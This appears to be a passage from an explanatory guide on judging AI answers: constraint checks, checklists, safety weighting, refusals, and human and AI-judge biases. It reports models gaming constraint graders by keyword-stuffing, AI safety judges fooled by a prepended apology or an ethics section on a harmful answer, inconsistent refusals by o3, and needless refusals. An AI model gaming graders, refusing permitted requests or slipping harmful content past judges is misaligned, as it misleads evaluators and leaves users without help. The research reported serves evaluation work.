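People, too, are worse at identifying broken constraints than met ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, human judges had an F1 score of 0.923 for identifying constraints that an answer met, but 0.744 for those it broke. (F1 combines how many of the cases a judge finds with how often the judge is right about them.) An evaluator who has marked every constraint as met should therefore look again for failures, especially in the answer they like more.

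### What code can check

A short program can check some constraints, such as whether an email ends with a "P.S.", without a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints of this kind. The constraints come from only 25 templates, and by 2025 even some small models scored above 80%.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned the templates rather than the general skill of following instructions. Their replacement benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, including one that requires twice as many statements as questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

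"Under 60 words" allows at most 59. A program can count words consistently, but someone has to decide whether to include a line such as "Here's your message:", which the tenant would delete before sending. IFBench reports two scores. The strict score checks the answer as written, and the loose score also checks it with the first or last line and some formatting marks removed. The loose score is probably fairer on length here, but removing the marks could hide the bold text that the tenant ruled out.

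The ban on apologies is harder to check with code. Searching for "sorry" would catch B but miss "I hate to trouble you", and it would wrongly flag "the boiler is in a sorry state". This fits the results in *VerIF* (2025), where code was better at verifying length, format and keywords, and AI judges were better at style and content.

Code like this also can't check whether an answer does what the user asked. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example from a model they had trained to satisfy constraints. The prompt combined a maths problem about the best price for potted flowers with requirements for at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, and gave no solution. The tenant's constraints have the same weakness, since "Heating Monday Friday" would pass as plain text, under 60 words and free of apologies.

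One remedy is to test content alongside format. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing documents, using code to check constraints such as word counts and an AI judge to check whether each section covers what it should. The results suggest that current models break constraints more often when those constraints apply to the whole document. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 out of 1 in that case, compared with 0.96 when each constraint applied to a named section. Some of the lost points may be the judge's mistakes, because it agreed only moderately with human labels (F1 of 0.73).

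### Grading with a checklist

A checklist turns a request into yes-or-no questions, so it can cover content as well as format. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to produce one automatically. A language model reads the request and several answers of varying quality, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. An AI judge then scores an answer 25 times on each item, and those scores are averaged. If a program can check the item exactly, its result is averaged in. The answer's total score is the weighted average over all items.

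The method can catch failures that a general impression misses. In one example, the user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. An AI judge with no checklist gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a checklist covering whether the text was in Spanish and accurately translated, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program passed both, so code alone would have missed the problem.

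Judging by a checklist misses any problem the checklist doesn't cover. When the researchers reviewed checklists for 50 requests, they rated the automatically generated ones 82% for comprehensiveness. They also found that models trained on checklist scores sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so they added an item to every checklist asking whether the answer addressed the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone. An evaluator could also add requirements that users rarely state, such as not inventing facts, to every checklist.

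The checklist method is also weaker on safety. On a test of whether judges prefer the safer answer, it scored 71.4%, compared with 93.0% for a leading reward model. A checklist drawn from the user's request may not cover whether a model should fulfill that request.

The method defines an acceptable answer as one that gets a "yes" on every item on the list, but it scores answers by averaging the items, so an answer can fail one and still score well. Whether that is reasonable depends on which item the answer failed.

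### Three ways to combine the results

Choosing A over B on the constraints required no weighing, but many pairs involve a trade-off. Suppose the tenant had also mentioned that the hot water still works. Answer C is accurate but has 61 words, two more than the limit allows. Answer D has 50 words but tells the landlord that the hot water is off too. C and D are otherwise equally good.

#### Strict priority

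Under strict priority, the evaluator ranks the criteria and looks at the second only if the answers tie on the first. If constraints come first, D wins, and the evaluator never considers its false claim. If accuracy comes first, C wins, and would still win at 600 words. Neither ranking accounts for how badly an answer fails. The rule is easy to apply consistently, though, and some benchmarks use a version of it. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) lists CFBench as combining constraints by priority, while IFEval averages them.

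Pyatkin and colleagues used a related rule to discourage keyword-stuffing in training. It starts with a score V for the constraints and adjusts it using a reward model's rating of the answer's general quality:

- V + 1, if V is above 0 and the quality rating is above a threshold
- V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and the quality rating is at or below the threshold
- V, if V is 0 or less

If the word limit is the only constraint checked and meeting it earns 1 point, C gets 0 because it is two words too long. D gets 2 if the reward model rates it highly and 0.5 if it doesn't, so D wins whatever the quality ratings are.

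#### Weighted sums

A weighted sum assigns points to each criterion and adds up the points each answer earns. If accuracy and the word limit are both pass or fail, C earns the points for accuracy and D earns the points for the word limit, so C wins whenever accuracy has the larger weight. The weights mostly reflect the evaluator's existing view of what matters, but the evaluator has to choose them before seeing the answers and apply them to every pair.

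Partial credit changes the picture. Suppose an answer loses credit for length in proportion to how far it exceeds the limit. C is 2 words over a maximum of 59, so it keeps 57/59 of the credit:

C − D = (a + 57w/59) − w = a − 2w/59

Now D wins only if the word limit has more than 29.5 times the weight of accuracy. That seems to better reflect how much two extra words matter in most messages.

How the list is written can also decide the result. With equal weights, C and D each fail one item and tie. If someone adds "Will the landlord know what needs repairing?", D fails that too and loses, although neither answer has changed. Goldstein and colleagues weight groups of items instead, giving 10% of the score to following the outline and 90% to everything else. This prevents a long list of headings from outweighing the content, but an answer could still make up for one disastrous error by passing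 many minor items.

#### Holistic judgment

A holistic judge considers everything together, without fixed weights. Most people would probably choose C, because the tenant can cut two words in seconds but might send the false claim without noticing it. A holistic judge can also consider details that a formula leaves out. If the landlord's repair form rejects anything over 59 words, the limit matters more, because the tenant can't submit C without trimming it. The drawback is that a holistic judge may also prefer B for its headings, and nobody can tell from the verdict why the judge chose it.

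The benchmarks above can't show which rule is best, because they mostly avoid trade-offs like this one. Wen and colleagues kept a pair only if one answer did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. They also removed ambiguous pairs, including those where the losing answer was better in some other respect. Malik and colleagues checked that meeting the constraint hadn't made the winning answer worse. These choices make the correct verdicts more reliable, but a judge could score perfectly on both tests and still handle C and D badly.

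An evaluator can sensibly use different rules for different cases. If one answer is at least as good on everything that matters and better on something, it wins without any weighting. If an answer fails in a way that makes it useless to this user, such as a message to a landlord in a language the landlord can't read, the requirement it failed should take strict priority over everything else, including polish. For the remaining trade-offs, the evaluator can compare how much each failure would harm the user and how easily the user could spot and fix it, then write down the reason for the verdict.

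An AI judge can receive the same instructions. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes reward models that score answers by a principle written in ordinary language, which may rank several criteria. For the tenant, the principle might be that a false statement to the landlord is worse than a few extra words, but an apology or a page of formatting is a real failure. Under that principle, A is better than B, and C is better than D.

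## How should safety count in a comparison?

Suppose a user writes, "I take apixaban and my knee hurts. How much ibuprofen can I take?" Apixaban is a blood thinner, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Answer A is a tidy schedule that suggests 400 mg of ibuprofen with breakfast, lunch and dinner, sets a limit of 1,200 mg a day, and recommends seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days. Answer B reads: "Please don't take any yet. Ibuprofen with apixaban can cause serious bleeding, so ask your doctor or pharmacist first."

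Many users would vote for A because they asked for a dose and A gives one. A would also do well on a checklist drawn from the request, and its dose is ordinary for adults taking over-the-counter ibuprofen. But A is dangerous because it omits the warning. B is clearly the better answer, even though it gives no dose, because someone who follows A could start bleeding before learning what it left out.

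Asking "Which is better?" doesn't prompt the evaluator to think about safety. Before comparing the answers, it is more useful to ask what could happen if the user acts on each one. The evaluator should also consider other people. Someone who wants to find an ex-partner's new address may be delighted with an answer that supplies it, but the user's reaction doesn't account for the ex-partner's interests.

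### Do clinicians vote for the safer answer?

A user may never have heard of a drug interaction that a doctor should know about, so Elhassan and colleagues examined whether medical experts' votes are a good guide to safety. They collected 26,804 pairwise comparisons from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries, who didn't know which models had written the answers. Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 counted as a failure, meaning that the answer could mislead or endanger someone.

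The table gives results for the four most preferred models and the two least preferred. The preference scores come from a Bradley-Terry model.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
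| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as the next, Gemini. Elhassan and colleagues point out that the preference ranking does not show this. However, the ranking barely separates the two models. Their scores differ by 0.09, which means that GPT-OSS would win about 52% of comparisons with Gemini, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

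The models also faced different tasks, because each specialty chose models that suited its work. The share of answers that failed on harmlessness or accuracy ranged from zero in general surgery, which had only 41 answers, to 89.9% for reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Neither GPT-OSS nor Gemini 2.5 Flash has a result for electrocardiogram images, so those images don't explain the gap between the two models. Other differences in their cases might.

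Individual votes are better evidence because both answers respond to the same case. In 5,168 of Elhassan and colleagues' comparisons, the clinician who voted also rated both answers. They report how often the preferred answer was rated worse on a criterion and how often it was rated no better. The difference between the two figures is how often the answers tied.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated worse | Rated the same | Rated better |
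|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' study, when clinicians rated two answers differently on harmlessness, they preferred the safer one about 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). When the accuracy ratings differed, they preferred the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. The paper emphasises that in 39 to 46% of votes the preferred answer was no better on a given criterion, and says these votes carry no positive safety signal. But in most of these votes the two answers were rated equal, and a clinician who considers two answers equally safe has to choose on some other ground.

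These percentages may be too high, since a clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. Even so, they don't suggest that clinicians ignore safety when they vote. The remaining 4% still matters, because in about 200 votes clinicians chose the answer they had themselves rated as more harmful.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted the votes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Harmlessness and accuracy ratings together scored 0.551, while a group of "surface" features scored 0.588. They take this as evidence that presentation slightly outweighs safety.

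The surface features include length, but also the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. An answer about ibuprofen that omits the bleeding risk is incomplete, so completeness partly measures safety. Each group also predicts most of what the other predicts. All the features together scored 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raised the score by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raised it by 0.143. The comparison also doesn't isolate length, so it doesn't show how many clinicians voted for an answer because it was longer.

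Some of the paper's claims don't match its tables:

- The text describes 13 models, but the main table has 12.
- The text says some of the most preferred models had negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, every model's average for harmlessness is positive. The only negative average for accuracy belongs to QwenVL Max, which ranked ninth.
- A figure gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. The table's preference scores and failure rates give about −0.06, or almost no relationship. (If −0.61 were right and higher numbers meant stronger preference, it would mean that preferred models failed *less* often.)
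- A table on the length of cases puts harmlessness failures at 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones. No model in the main table exceeds 18%, and an average can't be higher than its highest part, so the two tables must count failures differently.

The study gives good reason to record safety separately, since a hospital can't learn from a preference score how often a model's answers are dangerous. Its evidence that clinicians choose polish over safety is much weaker.

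### Ways to record safety

One overall vote doesn't show how much safety counted. An alternative is to collect separate labels, as in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Paid raters marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, then ranked the two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

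When Dai and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the raters agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of harmlessness judgments. When raters gave a single overall preference, agreement was 61.7%. Researchers inspected a tenth of the work, and their approval rate fell from at least 90% for the separate judgments to below 80% for the single preference. The improvement in agreement from separating the judgments is modest, but it makes sense because two raters may agree about what each answer does well and still weigh helpfulness and harm differently.

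Separate labels don't settle which answer should win. One option is to set a minimum safety standard, so that an unsafe answer can never beat a safe one. Dai and colleagues used a similar idea for training in *Safe RLHF*, maximizing helpfulness while keeping a harm score at or below zero. They couldn't easily enforce this limit for every answer, so they applied it to the average. Three answers with harm scores of −3, −3 and +4 would pass, even though the third is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* also gives no formal guarantee that a trained model will meet the limit. An evaluator with only two answers to judge can check each one instead of relying on an average.

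Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. If a clinician prefers one answer but rates the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the vote goes to the other answer, and the Bradley-Terry model is refitted. Based on the rates above, this would reverse at most about 6% of votes, but it changed the order of several models.

The rule is crude. It reverses a vote for an answer that scores +1 for harmlessness if the other scores +2, although both are safe. If both score −2, the vote stands and a dangerous answer wins. The rule can also turn a loss into a win for an unsafe answer if the preferred one was more dangerous.

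A minimum standard handles these cases better. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 medical questions. A gives 18 unsafe answers and B gives 7, and on three questions both answers are unsafe. The table compares the overall votes with the results under a minimum standard.

| Which answers are safe | Questions | Overall votes, A–B | With a minimum standard, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 78 | 46–32 | 46–32 |
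| Only B's | 15 | 9–6 | 0–15 |
| Only A's | 4 | 3–1 | 4–0 |
| Neither | 3 | 2–1 | No winner |
| Total | 100 | 60–40 | 50–47 |

The minimum standard cuts A's lead from 20 wins to three, but A still comes first, with more than twice as many unsafe answers as B. A hospital choosing between these models would need the failure rates (18% for A and 7% for B) as well as the result, and might reasonably choose B.

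A safety standard should rule out only answers that could cause real harm. If it rules out every answer with some conceivable risk, a model can win comparisons by refusing every request. Small differences in safety between two acceptable answers can count alongside accuracy, length and other qualities.

### Two unsafe answers

Suppose a third model tells the apixaban user to take ibuprofen "whenever it hurts", with no limit. Answer A is less dangerous, so it would win an overall vote, and the Bradley-Terry model would treat that win like any other. The evaluator should mark both answers as unsafe, so that neither gets a win.

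When both answers are unsafe, it is still worth recording which is worse, because a count of failures doesn't show how harmful the answers are. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) graded OpenAI models' unsafe answers on a four-level scale that combined how bad the harm could be with how likely it was. On questions related to dangerous biology, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from the older model, o3, fell into the two most harmful levels, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5.

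### Needless refusals

Suppose a healthy adult who takes no medicines asks for the usual dose of ibuprofen. One answer gives the dose on the packet with the standard warnings, and the other is only "I can't give medical advice." The refusal doesn't protect the user from anything, though it may look cautious, and it may leave them to guess the dose. Neither answer is unsafe, so a judge should prefer the useful one.

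Users' votes are a poor test of whether a refusal was needless, because people tend to dislike refusals in general. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) cites a study of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%. That study didn't adjust for differences between the requests that models refused and those they answered.

Kireyev reduced this problem by using the randomness in models' answers. A model that receives nearly the same request many times may refuse some and answer others, so Kireyev could compare what users did next. In seven of 13 model-dataset combinations, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. But a user may leave because a correct refusal disappointed them.

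*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people saw a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers and, in most groups, refusals. They were most satisfied with the correct answers. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with the refusals. The questions all had known answers, so the refusals were needless. People might be more forgiving of a refusal when an answer could hurt them. Still, if a wrong answer can be more satisfying than none, we should expect some users to vote for the ibuprofen schedule even if they have doubts about it.

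Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. An evaluator who sees one refusal at a time would miss that difference. Raters also disagree about refusals, as Zhang and colleagues found, so a two-to-one vote against a refusal may be weak evidence about its quality.

### Partial answers and flat refusals

B refuses to give a dose, but it is more useful than "I can't give medical advice" because it tells the user about the danger and whom to ask. It could do better by suggesting they ask the pharmacist about paracetamol, a painkiller that is often safer with a blood thinner, and by listing signs of bleeding that need urgent care.

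*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of withholding information. In the study, 480 people rated answers while imagining either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. Apart from full answers, they most liked partial ones that gave general information without details they could act on. These hurt measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Reward models often ranked the partial answers last, so training on their scores could discourage a kind of answer that users like.

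A partial answer isn't right just because people like it, though. The participants preferred full answers even when they imagined a malicious motive. And Zheng and colleagues designed the partial answers to be vague without indicating that anything had been left out. That would be risky for the apixaban user, who might read a general answer about knee pain, look up the missing dose elsewhere and never learn about the bleeding. A good partial answer should say what it leaves out and, where possible, why.

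Yuan and colleagues developed a training method for OpenAI that encourages partial answers when a full one would be unsafe. They call these answers "safe completions". Older models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse, so a small change in wording could make all the difference. In one example, o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting fireworks material from a distance when the request read like a technical problem. It refused when a more suspicious wording asked for the same information. The newer method judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent, and its reward is a simple product:

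reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the ibuprofen schedule gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and B gets 0.7 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so B wins. But multiplying doesn't set a strict minimum for safety. A borderline answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety earns 0.45, which still beats the flat refusal.

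Yuan and colleagues evaluated the method with an AI judge that graded the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. A flat refusal gets 1, general safety information gets 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. On malicious requests, the new method raised the average by more than a point, but some of that gain comes from the scale giving flat refusals the lowest grade.

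Their human test is more convincing. It covered 2,000 requests, and three to five people compared each pair of answers. They rated each answer's safety by their own standards, chose the more helpful answer, and then chose the one that better balanced safety and helpfulness. In the controlled comparison, where the two models were meant to differ only in their safety training, the judges rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and they also favoured it for balance. The separate safety ratings show that the new model didn't win by being less safe.

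Some requests still call for a refusal, so both answers in a pair may be refusals. An evaluator can then prefer the one that gives an accurate reason without accusing the user and offers something safe to do next. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the reasons models give when they refuse, and finds that most models give ethical reasons that shift the blame onto the user. That is unfair to someone with an innocent reason for asking. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer models towards the better kind of refusal.

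### Can wording fool an AI safety judge?

A refusal often begins with an apology, so an AI judge may learn to treat apologies as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) on 11 AI judges from 2023 and 2024. Their 2,303 pairs of answers covered misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harmful content. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that aircraft spray secret chemicals. The researchers added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before the tweets without changing them.

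In the first test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy of that answer and could call a tie. The researchers subtracted the share of comparisons won by the original from the share won by the copy, so an unbiased judge would score 0. With the apology added to the copy, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o scored 83 and nine of the 11 judges scored at least 39. Command R favored the original, scoring −49, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected at −2.

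This test exaggerates the practical effect, because the apology is the only difference between the two answers. In the second test, the judges compared answers from different models, and the researchers altered all of one model's answers. The apology changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers caused a larger shift, of up to 29 points. Both effects are large enough to reverse a close safety ranking.

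The researchers also made answers longer without changing their meaning. In the first test, most of the judges that reacted favoured the shorter version, and in the second, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Adding a fake source at the start and end of an answer tended to make judges rate the answer as less safe. These judges seem to have associated specific features with safety, and length wasn't an important one.

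Larger judges generally matched human verdicts more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently harder to fool. A judge can score well by looking for apologies if most of the safe answers in a test contain one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried taking a majority vote among several judges. The best panel combined three judges, including two with opposite position biases. It was more reliable than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts.

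An AI judge may also give too much credit for a responsible ending. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu request for tactics to run a deepfake advertisement using a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions and then a short section on ethics, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of that section.

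Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking AI judges about specific content instead of asking which answer is safer. For the apixaban user, the question could be "Does the answer tell the user to check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen?" Answer A has no such warning, and adding an apology to it wouldn't change that. But whoever writes the question has to know that apixaban and ibuprofen are dangerous together.

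## Do people favour longer and more polished answers than they should?

If the apixaban patient votes for the ibuprofen schedule over the warning, we can't tell from the vote alone whether they chose it because it is longer, neater and more confidently worded, or because it gives the dose they asked for.

Some studies look for patterns in votes on answers as models wrote them. Others are experiments that change one feature of an answer, which gives better evidence of what caused a verdict.

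### Patterns in votes

Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken conversations, human judges favoured the longer response by 12.9%. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text was associated with higher odds of winning on a French voting site, though the association was much weaker in conversations with several messages.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI made an early attempt to separate length from quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they used paid raters' comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. About 70% of the time, the raters preferred the largest model's summaries to those the posters had written themselves, but the model had learned to write longer summaries. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicted each verdict from who had written the two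 summaries and the log of the ratio of their lengths. When they set that log to zero, to estimate the result for summaries of equal length, the model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Those five points aren't necessarily bias. The standard for a summary was how well it conveyed the post to someone who couldn't read the original, within a limit of 48 tokens (roughly 35 words). A longer summary could convey more of the post.

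The same problem arose with news articles. Raters scored an article's first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the reference summary, taken from the news site's highlights, 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, and a regression predicted that they would score only 5.68 at the reference summary's length, which would attribute four fifths of the gap to length. But Stiennon and colleagues then read 20 cases in which a rater had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article, so the raters had good reasons for many of these verdicts.

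When someone edited a summary to improve it, other raters usually preferred the edited version, even if it was shorter. They preferred it 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% of the time when it was shorter. The gap might reflect length bias, or adding a missing fact might improve a summary more than removing an unnecessary phrase does.

The instructions given to raters can also affect how much they favour longer answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters judged how well each summary used its own length, as if a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens. With these instructions, length had no significant effect on the ratings.

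### Long wrong answers against short correct ones

Planted errors make a better test, because a false statement is not a good reason to prefer an answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways each, then edited the answers by hand. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

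The judges included 377 crowd workers, who made about 14 comparisons each. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. They each had a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, where an answer with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The table shows how many points a correct 100-word answer lost with each change.

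| Change to the correct 100-word answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to about 50 words | −121 | −133 |
| Spelling mistakes | −50 | −24 |
| Grammatical mistakes | −76 | −54 |
| One minor factual error | −17 | −25 |
| Several minor factual errors | −59 | −138 |
| Several major factual errors | −66 | −270 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered crowd workers' ratings more than filling it with serious errors did. Their ratings imply that the long answer with major errors would beat the short correct one in 58% of comparisons. One answer with major errors included ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga, in its advice for stress.

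The experts did better, and would choose the short correct answer over the long one with major errors about 69% of the time. But they rated the short correct answer almost the same as a long one with several minor errors.

Wu and Aji write in their abstract that answers with factual errors were rated higher than short or ungrammatical ones. That fairly describes the crowd workers' ratings, but the experts clearly preferred answers with bad grammar to answers with major factual errors. The lower ratings for correct answers cut to half their length aren't by themselves evidence of bias, since 100 words can hold more useful advice than 50. Wu and Aji also point out that the judging criteria included the level of detail.

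### People miss errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects people's judgements of answers. They gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and compared the results with ordinary answers. The requests were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the answers, another looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

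The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors in them but the crowd workers reported fewer. The crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate when the answers were cautious, but at about a tenth of the researchers' rate when they were assertive.

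The researchers' error rates come from only about 60 answers per instruction, so the apparent rise in real errors could be chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instruction changed more than the tone. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. Even so, the crowd workers missed so many errors in assertive answers that these problems probably don't explain the whole difference.

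Assertive answers also received slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary ones, and cautious answers received the lowest. Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, but good answers may sound more assertive because they have more content.

### Why might people favour length and polish?

Readers can see at once that an answer is long and well organised, but checking its facts takes time. Hosking and colleagues told the crowd workers who looked for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, including reading both answers and checking each for seven kinds of error.

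Wu and Aji's results suggest that many crowd workers didn't notice the errors. When asked only about accuracy, they rated short answers with major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. If they had seen the errors but cared more about length, the gap should have been much larger. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that a refusal, which is hard to miss, lowered an answer's overall score far more than a factual error did.

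People may also take length as a sign of knowledge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how confident it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra text didn't make it more accurate. The participants rated one answer at a time, but someone choosing between two answers could easily make the same mistake.

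People may also reward signs of effort. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants found responses more thoughtful after a wait of 9 to 20 seconds than after 2 seconds. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares votes for stored answers that appeared all at once with votes for answers that unfolded on the screen. Long answers did 48 percentage points worse in the votes when they appeared all at once, and short answers did 19 points worse. A long answer that arrives instantly may look as if no effort went into it. But a large block of text may also be unpleasant to read, and a separate analysis found no clear relationship between expected length and the size of the penalty.

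People may also value length as a sign of completeness without reading everything. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of health chatbots, participants often scanned the longer answers for the relevant parts. When asked about length, they tended to say they valued longer and more comprehensive answers. Only 11 people took part, so this is weak evidence at most.

Another explanation is that well-written text feels true because it is easy to take in, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Hosking and colleagues' study, tone clearly affected the crowd workers, but complex language made little difference to how many factual errors they reported. Wu and Aji's judges had trouble spotting spelling and grammar mistakes even when asked to judge the language. People may therefore respond more to how sure an answer sounds than to how well written it is.

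### What raters read before they choose

Raters may also skim. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. They kept the text blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, which let them estimate which words each person read and for how long.

The raters rarely skipped the start of an answer but skipped more and more words towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words in rejected answers and 15.6 in chosen ones. Many seem to have decided partway through.

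Raters reread at least one section in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the rejected answer in 25%, and the request in 26%. Of the raters who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made. Raters never went back to the request in nearly three quarters of trials, and a rater who doesn't reread it could easily forget a word limit by the end of the second answer.

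A rater who skims could miss padding or mistakes near the end of an answer and rate it too highly, or miss useful advice that comes last and rate it too low. The study doesn't show that skimming causes length bias, and some skipping is sensible, since a rater needn't finish an answer that has already gone badly wrong.

Raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of judgments. But agreement is a weak test of quality here, because two people who read only the opening paragraphs may agree and both miss the same error. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed, while switching between the answers was more common among those who disagreed. Reading with the mouse was also slower and less natural than usual.

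### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

An answer can also please a user by taking their side. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement isn't warranted.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choice with the others held fixed. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, but the raters also favoured truthful answers.

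In a separate test, the researchers wrote requests around 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that defended it. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 false answers and the workers couldn't look anything up. The workers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement.

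Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference in a newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user, and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones in three datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers imagining they were the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
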